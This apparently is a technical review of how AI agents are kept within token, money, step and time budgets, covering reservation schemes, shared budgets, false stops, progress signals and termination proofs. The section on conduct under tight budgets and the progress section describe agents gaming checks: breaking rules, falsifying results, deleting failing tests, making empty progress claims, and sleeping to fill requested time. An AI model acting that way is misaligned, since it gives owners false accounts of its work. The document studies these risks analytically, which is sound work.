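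The library is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that uses the same budget twice. For a single agent, this compiler check made no difference. A four-line Python counter using the same worst-case estimates enforced the cap just as well because it also checked the budget before each call.

### Reservation, dispatch and settlement

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes this procedure in more detail. Agent libOS is a research prototype that manages agents much as an operating system manages programs. For a model call, it works as follows:

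1. The harness works out the most the call could use and refuses the call if the remaining budget can't cover it.
2. It reserves that amount and stores a record of the intended call, in a single database transaction.
3. It rechecks that the call is still permitted and dispatches it to the provider.
4. It records the outcome as completed, failed or unknown.
5. It settles the reservation by charging what the call used and returning the rest to the budget.

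A check without a reservation holds nothing back, so two simultaneous calls could both pass on the strength of the same remaining balance.

Suppose a run makes three calls, with inputs of 10,000, 14,000 and 18,000 tokens. Each response is limited to 4,000 tokens but uses only 1,000.

| Call | Used so far | Reserved for this call | Credit needed | Used after settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 |
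| 2 | 11,000 | 18,000 | 29,000 | 26,000 |
| 3 | 26,000 | 22,000 | 48,000 | 45,000 |

The run uses 45,000 tokens but needs a budget of 48,000. With a budget of 46,000, the harness would refuse the third call even though it would have fitted, which is a false stop. The harness could avoid this by limiting the last response to 2,000 tokens, which would still fit. Similarly, TokenOps runs a worst-case check that either shortens the next response or halts the run. If three helpers made the same calls at the same time, the harness would have to reserve tokens for all of them at once, and the run would need a budget of 54,000.

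Settlement is harder when a call goes wrong. If Agent libOS can establish that the call never started, it releases the whole reservation. But if the connection breaks after dispatch, the provider may have done the work and charged for it. Agent libOS then counts the full reservation as used unless it has a better measurement, so losing the third response in the example would bring the recorded total to 48,000. It also won't automatically repeat the call, since the provider may have acted on it even though no reply arrived.

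Agent libOS treats several attempts to reach the provider as one logical call with one reservation, and Zhang warns that its counters do not represent the exact number of requests or the money spent.

The worked example assumes that the exact size of each input is known, but in practice the harness may have to estimate it. Khan's default method estimates the number of tokens from the length of the text in bytes and adds a safety margin. It reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. Counting tokens with the provider's method brought reservations close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds to every call.

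Reserving far more than a task costs leaves part of the budget unusable. In a trial with an existing Rust framework, Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents. The harness served 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. Each task cost a little under a fifth of a cent, but the harness reserved about one cent for each, so it couldn't use the last cent, which would have paid for about five more tasks.

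A reservation based on the cap on response length can also be too small. Some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and Khan notes that providers bill for it even though the cap may not cover it. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls on reasoning and using the reservation as a backup.

### One budget for several agents

In Docker's software, agents that refer to the same budget draw from one shared amount. Docker explains that if ten helpers each received their own copy of a $2 budget, the run could spend $20.

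Microsoft found the same mistake in its own test system. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate programs under a shared $2 cap for the run, but each counted its own spending from zero. Together they could have spent $4 while passing every check. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into a shared ledger. By default, though, TokenOps reads a local copy of the total before a call and updates the ledger just afterwards. This avoids delaying every call, but simultaneous calls can go ahead on an out-of-date total. A stricter setting reads the ledger before every call.

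Even if helpers read the shared total before each call, they can overspend if they check it at the same time. Khan gave three helpers a joint budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and had them call a model simultaneously. Each call cost 23 units. In the faulty version, a helper checked the total, made its call and then recorded the cost. All three checked the total before any had recorded its cost, so they spent 69 units in all 30 trials.

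The fix was a lock, which lets only one helper at a time check the budget and reserve from it. The harness reserved 31 units per call, so it admitted one helper and refused the other two, because two reservations would have come to 62 units, which was over the budget. Khan also tried dividing the budget among the helpers in advance. With 20 units each, no helper could cover its reservation, and the run did nothing. With a joint budget of 100 units, each helper's share was 33, and all three calls went ahead.

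*Agent Contracts*, the paper that described the 47,000-dollar loop, divides a budget by a *conservation rule*. For every resource, the total consumption of all agents must not exceed the run's budget. If agent *j* consumes *c*ⱼ and the run's budget is *B*, then Σ*c*ⱼ ≤ *B*. An agent that delegates work can pass on only part of its own budget, so adding helpers or levels of helpers doesn't increase the total budget.

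Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10 to 15% of the token budget in reserve and dividing the rest equally, by the expected difficulty of each job, or by the agents' requests, with a cap on what each may claim. Suppose a run has 100,000 tokens, with 10,000 held in reserve, and three agents whose jobs have difficulty weights of 4, 3 and 2. The agents receive 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tokens. If the first agent finishes after using 25,000, its unused 15,000 joins the reserve, and the harness then has 25,000 to give to an agent that needs more.

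Agent libOS reaches a similar result by counting each use of a resource against the agent responsible and every agent above it. A helper three levels down can run out because of its own use or because the run as a whole has no budget left.

### The four Agent Contracts experiments

Ye and Tan tested their scheme with two small models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family.

| Task | Comparison | Main result |
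|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing code, 70 problems | 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds, against no token limit and 6 rounds | 90% fewer tokens; 52.9% solved against 60.0% |
| Research by three agents, 50 topics | Divided budgets and tool limits, against none | No division exceeded the total |
| Logic puzzles, 50 | Limits of 8, 10 and 30 seconds, with more reasoning at each level | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
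| Crisis messages, 24 scenarios | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds, against neither | 23% fewer tokens; no significant difference in quality |

In the coding experiment, one agent wrote a program and another tested it, then either approved it or asked for changes. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the variance between runs was 525 times lower. Because variance is based on squared differences, the typical spread fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly 73,000 tokens to 3,200, which makes it much easier to plan a budget.

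The token cap probably had little to do with the saving. The capped runs averaged 3,461 tokens, with so little variance over 70 runs that none can have used more than about 30,000 of the 50,000 allowed. The saving must have come from the other differences between the two conditions. The capped agents had half as many rounds, and their prompts included running updates on how much budget they had used. The experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

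The capped agents solved 37 of the 70 problems, and the uncapped agents solved 42. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but a real loss of that size could easily go undetected with so few problems. Even so, the uncapped agents used almost nine times as many tokens per solved problem, which would not be worthwhile for most owners.

No violations of the conservation rule were reported in the research experiment's 50 trials, yet in one of them an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the harness stopped it. The test missed this because it checked the budgets that the harness handed out, which never added up to more than the total, while the rule concerns what the agents consume. Checks between calls can't guarantee that the rule holds, since one large call can overrun an agent's share and use up the reserve. Quality varied much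 less among runs with budgets than among runs without them, but most of that difference came from a single failed run in the group without budgets.

In the logic puzzles, the middle setting had a limit of ten seconds but an average time of 12.5 seconds, which suggests that the limit didn't cut off calls already in progress. Time and reasoning effort rose together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

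In the experiment on crisis messages, a limit helped one agent finish its work. Without limits, the same agent kept evaluating its draft and never submitted anything.

### How limits fail in working systems

Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of budget overruns from the public issue pages of 21 agent projects, along with 47 entries on missing or faulty budget features. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, and 22 concern the visibility of costs. Khan searched for failures, so the collection can't show how common they are, and a second rater agreed only moderately with the grouping. The collection is more useful for showing how an existing limit can fail. In one project, for instance, a token limiter did not run on every pass through the loop.

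An agent can exceed a limit if the count resets partway through its work. The spending cap in the Claude Agent SDK covers only the current call to the toolkit, which can include many model calls. When a program resumes an earlier session, the earlier spending doesn't count against the cap, and a command that clears the conversation also restarts the budget. A program that resumes a session ten times with a $5 cap could therefore spend $50. Anthropic warns that the final report may show a cost of zero after a crash, so a program that adds up these reports could undercount its spending.

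In Guild chats, the call and token budgets reset with every user message. That makes sense when a person reads each answer before replying, but a script could presumably keep renewing the budgets by sending more messages. For automatically triggered runs, Guild counts the whole run toward the budgets, including work done by helpers. Docker's budgets persist across messages and reset with each new session.

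Other limits apply to a single request or an API key rather than to a whole run. Companies often send model requests through a gateway, a shared service that checks each request and charges it to an API key. Microsoft points out that a gateway can't link requests that belong to the same run, especially if the run uses several keys or providers. A limit on each request doesn't cap the number of requests. A monthly limit on a key may eventually stop a runaway run, but by then the run may have used up the money for everyone else who shares the key. Microsoft's remedy is to give the run an identifier and pass it with every call, so that one budget can cover all the calls.

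People also mistake alerts for caps, but an alert leaves the run going until somebody reads it and acts. The accounting agent spent more than $800 a minute, so a ten-minute delay would have cost over $8,000. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* ranks organisations by how they control spending. Those at the lowest level discover overruns in the monthly bill, those at the next have account budgets with basic alerts, and only at the third do organisations enforce automatic cutoffs throughout.

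Finally, some calls fall outside every budget the owner has set. Guild lets administrators set a monthly budget for each user, but a chat started with an API key has no identifiable user, so the user budget doesn't block it. One of the token-use fields in the Claude Agent SDK leaves out helper agents, so a cap based on that field doesn't cover them. In one project in Khan's collection, the expensive calls came from the component that was supposed to observe the agent. That component sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call.

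## How large a limit should be, and whether agents can plan within one

A tight limit causes *false stops*, halting runs that would have succeeded. A loose limit lets failing runs use more resources before they end. Suppose an agent attempts 100 similar tasks with a limit of 40 steps each. Sixty runs succeed, after 25 steps on average, and the limit stops the other forty. Together, the runs use 3,100 steps, or about 52 per success.

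Now suppose the owner doubles the limit to 80. Fifteen of the forty stopped runs would succeed after another 20 steps on average, and the other twenty-five would use all 40 extra steps and still fail. The higher limit uses 1,300 more steps and produces fifteen more successes, or about 87 extra steps for each. The average over all 75 successes is 59 steps, so an owner who looks at the average will underestimate how many steps each extra success takes. The difference in money is larger, since later steps cost more. Raising the limit makes sense if a finished task is worth more than those 87 steps cost, but the owner can't tell without knowing how many of the stopped runs would have finished.

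### How many stopped runs would have finished

A limit well above the length of a typical run can still stop runs that would have succeeded. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* describes a coding agent, built on the model Kimi K3, that worked on five tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. The median run took between 12 and 38 turns, depending on the task, but a limit of 60 turns stopped 112 runs. When these were run again with a limit of 120 turns, 108 completed successfully. Agents with sparse instructions needed more turns, so the 60-turn limit stopped them more often.

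The 96% rate is close to the worst case because the agent solved these five tasks between 86% and 99.8% of the time, so almost any run that the limit stopped would probably have succeeded without it. The reruns also started from scratch, so some may have finished within the original 60 turns.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) found more mixed results on harder work. Its agents had a budget of 5 million tokens to turn a language model's ability at a task into a cheap artifact that could do the task at scale. The harness stopped 21 runs for exceeding the budget, and the researchers repeated them without the limit. Some agents improved substantially. But 48 of the study's 60 runs had originally fallen below the underlying model's performance, and the shortfall generally remained after the researchers removed the limit. Many weak solutions came from agents that had never run out of budget.

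A limit can also reveal that agents are wasting turns or tokens. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task, a small allowance compared with more recent tests. They checked that every task was solvable within those limits. Running out of turns or tokens still accounted for five of the eleven failures (45%) of GPT-4.1 agents in a retail workload and five of the six (83%) in a customer-records workload, though these percentages come from very few runs.

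The causes are more informative than the percentages. In the customer-records tasks, one tool could return more than 200 cases, and the agent then had to write out the whole list again as input to a tool that computed an average. Song and colleagues changed the first tool to return the average along with the cases, and three of the five exhausted tasks came out correct under the same limit. In the retail tasks, agents took four to seven turns to fetch a user's profile and then the user's orders. Combining the two requests fixed another three tasks. Doubling the limit might have fixed these runs too, but the waste would have continued.

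The reverse happened in a medical workload. After Song and colleagues helped agents find complete patient records, the agents read more data, and four runs exhausted a limit that had stopped none before. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) reports that, with a fixed limit of 24 turns, compressing an agent's history tenfold cut the share of work it completed from 83% to 66%, because the agent had to look up information that the compression had removed. A limit may therefore become too tight when the tools or memory in an agent's harness change.

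### Whether a long run is a failing run

If failing runs were reliably longer than successful ones, an owner could set the limit just above the usual length of a success and cut off few runs that would have succeeded. Two studies appear to support this. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents and found that failed runs were on average between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same pattern for every agent it examined, with gaps from 14% to 112%.

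But the pattern reversed when the second study compared runs on the same task. On 263 of 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were longer, and across these tasks they averaged 10% more steps. Agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take longer whatever the outcome.

Both findings can hold at once. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and succeeds on 90, taking 11 steps for each success and 10 for each failure. It also attempts 100 hard tasks and succeeds on 10, taking 55 steps for each success and 50 for each failure. Successes average 15.4 steps overall and failures 46, yet on each kind of task successes take 10% longer than failures. On the hard tasks, a limit of 30 steps would stop all 90 failures but also all 10 successes.

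The comparison within tasks also has a weakness, because it compares different agents. More thorough agents may both take more steps and succeed more often, in which case giving a less thorough agent more steps wouldn't help it. Still, the result is a good reason to set limits by type of task, or by subtask, instead of using one limit for all tasks.

### What a larger limit buys

A higher limit only helps an agent that uses it well. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) varied the limit for agents on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The score is the share of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passes. The paper compared two ways of controlling the same workers. Under direct control, a model chooses each action in one call after reading the full history. Under staged control,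 it makes separate calls to assess progress, propose next steps, weigh them against the remaining budget and assign the work.

| Model and control | Score at 400 calls | Score at 1,200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct | about 64% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.5, staged | 64.1% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, staged | 56.6% | 67.2% |

With GPT-5.5 under direct control, the agent used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, so the higher limit rarely affected it. With Opus 4.8, the direct agent doubled its calls from 376 to 768 but gained less than three points. The staged agents used nearly all their calls and gained more, but with Opus 4.8 the overhead of staging hurt performance badly at the smallest allowance. The right limit therefore depends on how the agent makes decisions as well as on the task. Dahal and colleagues were testing their own design, and the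 same number of calls can use different numbers of tokens.

For time limits, the speed of the model matters too. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested different sizes of a model on a text adventure game. When the time limit was short and the game responded instantly, the version with 8 billion parameters beat those with 14 and 32 billion because it could make more moves. When each move took about 50 seconds, speed no longer helped, and the largest model did best.

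### Asking the agent how much it still needs

An agent that knew how much more of a resource it would need could warn its owner early or stop a hopeless run. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can make this estimate. They recorded an agent attempting a task, then replayed the recording to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, the model saw the work so far and the total resources used, and had to either give a range for the remaining use or declare the task impossible. The replay keeps the resources used for estimating out of the task's total, but it also means that the estimates never influenced a live run.

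A range scores above zero only if it contains the amount of resources the run still needs, and narrower ranges score higher. If that amount is *R* and the range from *a* to *b* contains it, the score is 1 − (*b* − *a*)/*R*, or zero if that is negative. For a run that needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7, and a range of 1,100 to 1,200 scores zero.

Lin and colleagues tested five models in four environments:

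- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a cap of 2,500 tokens
- Search-R1, which requires several linked searches, with a cap of 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, with a cap of 160 turns
- Warehouse, a supply-chain simulation with budgets for money, time and storage space

Models that were good at a task were not reliably good at estimating the resources they would need for it. On Search-R1, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, 75.8%, but its estimated ranges contained the actual resource use only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across the 20 pairings of model and environment, the correlation between success and estimation was about 0.35. With so few pairings, that figure is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one, so it doesn't establish that the two are nearly independent.

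The models' optimism is better established. In all 20 pairings, they underestimated the resources still needed more often than they overestimated them, and weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. In failing runs, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after the agent had used 60% of the budget. Their judgement changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

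### What early stopping saves and what it loses

Lin and colleagues then applied a simple rule to the recordings that stops a run the first time the model declares the task impossible.

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | Turns of successful runs wrongly judged impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
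| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

These savings look high for models that recognise failure so late. They may be high because a single answer of "impossible" ends the run, even if the model would have judged the task possible again a turn later.

The last column understates the false stops for the same reason. A successful run contains many turns, and a wrong verdict at any one of them ends it. Lin and colleagues report that the rule lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. With 448 runs per model, that is roughly 7 to 19 lost successes, compared with 142 to 279 successes without the rule. The rule therefore stopped about 3% to 13% of the runs that would have succeeded, depending on the model.

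For many owners that would be a good trade, but live savings would probably be smaller, because the reported savings don't count the tokens used to ask the model for an estimate at every turn. The rule saved almost nothing on Search-R1, where runs were short. It saved most on Warehouse and SWE-bench, and in Warehouse the researchers had deliberately made half of the targets unreachable. Even in these tests, between 42% and 63% of failed runs never triggered the rule, so a harness that used it would still need a hard limit.

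### Predicting and controlling time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked similar questions about running time, with newer models and live runs. They told agents to work on a task "for a full" period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and removed the tasks' usual time limits. Each agent attempted each of the 222 tasks at three requested lengths, with the longest typically 16 times the shortest.

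| Agent | Finished within 5% of the request | Typical miss | Change in running time for a request 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times longer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times longer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times longer |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in OpenAI's harness and Astra in Anthropic's, most of the difference between the two models remained. Even Astra overran by more than 5% in 34% of its runs, though usually by a small margin. A small overrun is harmless when an owner asks for about an hour of work, but it would break a strict deadline.

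Agents that finished on time hadn't always worked the whole time. Among 158 Astra runs with clear enough records, the agent appeared to finish early in 14 and then ran a sleep command until the time was up. In 74 others, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. The longest time requests raised the score on 23 to 25% of tasks and left it unchanged on nearly two thirds. An owner who asks for ten hours may therefore pay for one hour of work and nine hours of checking or waiting.

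Agents were worse at predicting how long a task would take when nobody set a duration. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. BAGEN found the opposite, that agents were optimistic, but the two results don't contradict each other. BAGEN asked mainly about tokens in the middle of a run, while AgentTime asked newer models, before they started, how many minutes a task would take. Together they suggest that an owner can't correct an agent's estimates by always adding or always subtracting a margin.

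Estimates made after a run were much more accurate, but they relied on clues in the record, such as timestamps. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see those clues and by a factor of 5.38 when the researchers removed them. An agent that has to manage its time should therefore have access to a clock.

### Training agents to keep to a budget

BAGEN includes a training experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training on examples from Sokoban raised the model's accuracy at judging whether a task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. Its predicted cost ranges improved less. After further training by trial and reward, they contained the true cost 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. In related tests, trained models kept only 17 to 36% of their score when tested on a different task.

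In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to act within a budget rather than just estimate one. They used two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and set budgets for steps, tokens or tool calls. The prompt stated the total and remaining budget at every turn. Before this training, the larger model solved only 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. It exceeded its token budget in more than half of its runs.

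The researchers compared several rules for rewarding the agent. All the rules below give 1 for a success within budget and 0 for a failure within budget, but they differ in the reward for going over budget.

| Rule | Treatment of a run that would exceed its budget | Average gap to the best rule at each budget |
|---|---|---|
| Trunc | The run stops at the budget and earns credit for success so far | 7.56 points |
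| Gate | The run continues but earns 0 | 3.33 points |
| Gate-Neg | The run continues but earns −1 | 6.00 points |
| Dual | The run continues and loses up to 1 point, depending on how far it overspends and how often such runs do | 2.92 points |

A hard stop during training (Trunc) was one of the less effective ways to teach an agent to succeed within a budget. The harness forces every training run to comply, so compliance doesn't show that the agent has learned to stop. Under Gate, the agent can overspend and learn that the extra work earns nothing. Gate-Neg generally produced the fewest overruns, but its agents solved fewer tasks within budget than Gate's, perhaps because they became hesitant near the limit.

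The best-trained agents changed how they worked. They made about 1.9 tool calls per step when they had ten steps, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. In AppWorld, they also coped with budgets not seen in training. None complied perfectly, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget "still requires a cutoff". Their evidence comes from two small models in simulated settings, mostly with one training run per rule, so larger models might do better. But even an agent that complies 99% of the time would exceed its budget on one run in a hundred, and without a cutoff nothing would limit the size of the overrun.

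### Whether to show the agent its budget

Showing agents their budget takes little effort and can prevent a common failure, where the agent is still gathering information when it reaches the limit. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents 120 commands per turn of a conversation and, after each command, displayed how many they had used. Without the display, agents tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. *CodeClash* (2025), a programming contest between models, shows the step number and the money spent, each with its limit, after every step.

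But displaying a budget only helps if the agent can act on it, and Lamb and colleagues' untrained models overspent even though they could see how much budget remained. Ma and colleagues found something similar when they gave models a timer and a limit of three quarters of their usual reasoning time. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.1 used the timer on 40% of problems and finished a third of them on time. DeepSeek-V3.2 used it on every problem and also finished only a third on time.

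A constant reminder of the budget might also make an agent too cautious. Dahal and colleagues withhold the remaining budget from the stage that proposes next steps and reveal it only at the stage that chooses among them, so that valuable ideas still get considered even if they would use a lot of the budget. They did not test this choice separately. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) points out that earlier cost-aware evaluations never randomly varied the budget or whether the agent knew about it. Most of the evidence for displaying budgets therefore comes from harness builders' experience, which seems good enough for a measure that is so easy to add.

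### Conduct under a tight budget

An agent that sees its budget running out might also skip tests, break a rule to get more resources, or falsify the result that a progress gate will check. *PropensityBench* (2025) deliberately creates this kind of temptation. Every task comes with a safe tool and a harmful one, and either can complete it. The benchmark then adds pressure, such as time limits and scarce resources, because models with extensive safety training rarely choose a harmful option in a neutral setting.

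PropensityBench is therefore a stress test of a model's willingness to do harm. Scenarios built around a harmful shortcut can show that a model will take one, but not how often an ordinary limit of 50 steps would lead to misconduct in a job without such a shortcut.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes a kind of pressure closer to that of a resource limit. It arises when an agent works out that it can't complete the task within its constraints, without anyone threatening it or urging it on. The paper's hypothesis is that even a benign agent may then drift from its safety rules. If so, a limit set too low could cause misconduct as well as false stops, and the risk would be greatest for tasks that the agent can't finish honestly within the budget.

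Pressure doesn't always have this effect. In one case from *Instrumental Choices* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.5 managed computing services that had no credits left and a shortfall of 900. The provider might slow the services within six hours, but an official extension would take 72 hours. Company policy required the finance department to approve any transfer of credits from another team. The agent reduced its own services to their documented safe minimums, which cut the shortfall to 500, then reported the rest and left the task incomplete. The paper pairs this run with another in which an agent faced the same obstacle but made a different decision about the boundary. It warns that its examples don't show how common either response is.

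The evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that scarcity can tempt an agent to break rules and that responses vary. Researchers would need to give the same agent the same ordinary tasks under tight and loose limits and count the violations to measure how much a resource limit adds to the risk. Meanwhile, owners can give agents a way to report honestly that a task is unfinished. The GPT-5.5 agent was able to record that its budget problem needed further action, but a harness that accepts only finished tasks gives an agent no credit for such a report.

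## What counts as progress

Whether an agent should get more of its owner's budget depends on whether it is making progress, which a harness usually can't measure directly. The harness can more easily record three other things. In the job with twenty failing tests, suppose that after ten steps the agent has read six files and run the tests twice, which is *activity*. Its two edits to the date function are a *change in the state of the world*, and its statement that the main bug is fixed is a *claim*. The owner cares about an *advance toward the goal*, which here means that less work remains before all twenty tests pass.

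An agent that rereads the documentation is active but changes nothing, and one that reformats the code may change every file without fixing a test. An agent can also make progress without changing a file, for example by working out that twenty test failures have a single cause. It can claim progress in any of these cases, or when it has done nothing, because a claim takes only a sentence to write.

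*Progress* here means a change in the world, or in what the agent has found out, that reduces the work left before the completion condition holds. *Verified progress* is progress that a check outside the agent has confirmed. The remaining work usually can't be measured, so harnesses rely on proxy signals.

### What each signal establishes

The table lists five progress signals, from weakest to strongest.

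| Signal | What it establishes | How a run can pass without advancing |
|---|---|---|
| The log grows | The agent's software is still writing | The agent repeats one failing command |
| No call repeats | The agent isn't doing exactly the same thing again | The agent tries a slightly different useless repair each time |
| Files or records change | Something in the world is different | The agent reformats the code |
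| A subtask passes its test | One stated condition holds at that moment | The agent fixes the seventh test and breaks the twelfth |
| A measured distance to the goal falls | Less remains, by the chosen measure | The agent deletes failing tests |

Bernstein's *ProgressWatch*, a component of software that launches and supervises coding agents, counts any change in the size or modification time of an agent's session log as progress. It checks the log every 30 seconds by default. After 120 seconds without a change, it reports a stall, and after 300 seconds it returns a verdict that the supervising program uses to kill the agent.

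This is a *heartbeat*, a regular sign that a program is still running, and it has the same weakness as the watchdog timer in the first section. It can catch an agent that has crashed or hung, but it would presumably have missed the accounting agent that made 15,000 calls in under an hour, because that agent's log would have kept growing. The supervisor may also kill a healthy run. If an agent's software writes to the log only when a command ends, a test suite that runs for six minutes will look like a stall. So far the check works only with Claude's log. For other agents, Bernstein checks only whether the process has exited, which is weaker still.

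A repetition detector compares each tool call with recent ones and raises an alarm after, say, three matches. It should compare results as well as calls. In the date fix, the agent ran the same test at the first and fourth steps, and the second run mattered because the result had changed. But if a result includes the time of day, an exact comparison will treat every result as new. A looser comparison catches more loops but also stops more agents that are working methodically through similar records.

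The detector could compare the state of the project instead. An ordinary program with no outside input will repeat itself forever once it returns to exactly the same complete state. An agent's complete state includes its history, which normally grows at every step, so the whole agent almost never returns to an earlier state, but its files can. If each fix breaks another test, as in the earlier cycle through the seventh, twelfth and third tests, the files may eventually return to an earlier version. The harness can detect this by storing a short fingerprint of each version. A match is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the agent is stuck, since an agent that undoes a failed experiment also restores the old files and now has the result of the experiment to work from.

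Counting changed files excludes runs in which the agent only reads and talks, but it doesn't show whether the changes bring the agent closer to the goal. A passing subtask does show this, provided that somebody wrote the test before the work began and the agent can't alter it, but it covers only one part of the job at one moment. A measure of distance to the goal, such as the number of failing tests, covers the whole job, but only as well as the measure matches what the owner wants. If nineteen of twenty failing tests are trivial to fix and the other takes a week, the job can look nearly finished when a week of work remains.

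### A quantity that cannot fall for ever

Turing's 1936 result on halting does not rule out proofs that particular programs halt. In 1949 he proposed a way to construct such proofs, advising the programmer to supply "a quantity which is asserted to decrease continually and vanish when the machine stops" (quoted in Apt and Olderog, 2019, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*).

Turing's example was a routine that computes a factorial, *n*! = 1 × 2 × … × *n*, using only addition. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, a modern version for the proof tool Why3, uses the quantity *n* − *r* for the main loop, where *r* counts completed passes. For *n* = 4, the quantity goes 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the loop stops. A second loop inside it does the additions and needs its own quantity.

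The argument requires the quantity to fall on every pass and to belong to a set of values in which nothing can keep falling for ever. Mathematicians call such a set *well-founded*. The whole numbers from zero upwards are well-founded, but fractions aren't, because 1, ½, ¼ and so on can keep shrinking without end. *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) included termination in a rigorous standard for proofs about programs, and well-founded sets became the usual tool for proving it.

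The quantity that proves termination may not be an obvious one to watch. *A Closer Look at Termination* discusses a small program that returns 91 for every whole number up to 100. Its loop uses two variables, *a*, which starts as the input, and *b*, which starts at 1:

- If *a* is 100 or less, add 11 to *a* and 1 to *b*.
- If *a* is above 100 and *b* is not 1, subtract 10 from *a* and 1 from *b*.
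- Otherwise stop, and return *a* − 10.

Both variables rise and fall, so neither can be used on its own to prove that the loop ends. But 21*b* − 2*a* + 201 falls by one on every pass and, for these inputs, never drops below zero. When *a* starts at 99, the expression takes the values 24, 23, 22, 21 and 20, and the loop stops after four passes. Someone watching only *a* would see it jump between 99 and 111 with no visible trend.

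A harness can limit the attempts at each item in a countable task so that the task must end. Suppose an agent has to convert 20 spreadsheets to a new format. The harness allows three attempts at each and takes a spreadsheet off the list when a conversion passes its check or the third attempt fails. It never adds to the list. The number of attempts left starts at 60 and falls by at least one each time, so the job ends within 60 attempts whatever the model outputs. Each attempt also needs its own limit on steps and time, or the run could hang inside one. These limits guarantee only that the job ends, and all 20 conversions might still fail.

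A step limit works for the same reason. The number of steps left falls by one at every step and can't go below zero, so any task will end as long as each step does. But the number of steps left doesn't measure how much of the work is done. The number of failing tests does, but it can rise again after it falls, so on its own it doesn't prove that the run will end.

Now suppose the owner asks the agent to find out why customers are leaving. Each answer can raise further questions, so the agent may have more open questions after a good day's work than before it. Nobody knows of a quantity that falls at every step of this task and reaches zero when the explanation is complete.

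Even a few lines of arithmetic can lack such a quantity. One example starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, the sequence peaks at 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 steps. Every starting number tried so far eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved that all of them do.

### What a monitor can enforce

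Proving termination means analyzing a program before it runs, but a harness more often has to evaluate a run in progress, which limits what it can guarantee.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, separate two kinds of property. They treat a run as an endless sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its final state for ever, and a property as a set of such sequences. A *safety property* means that some bad thing never happens. If a run σ violates a safety property *P*, there is a point after which nothing can repair the violation. In symbols, where σᵢ is the first *i* states of the run:

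σ ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *i* such that σᵢβ ∉ *P* for every continuation β

A *liveness property* means that something good eventually happens. However badly a run has gone so far, some continuation would still satisfy the property:

for every finite opening α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ *P*

Alpern and Schneider attach a footnote from Cicero to this idea, "While there's life there's hope."

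"The agent never edits a file outside the project folder" is a safety property. "The agent eventually finishes" is a liveness property, and so is "the agent keeps making progress" if there is no deadline for that progress. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the test-fixing job, "the agent finishes with all twenty tests passing" combines "the agent never finishes while a test is failing" with "the agent eventually finishes".

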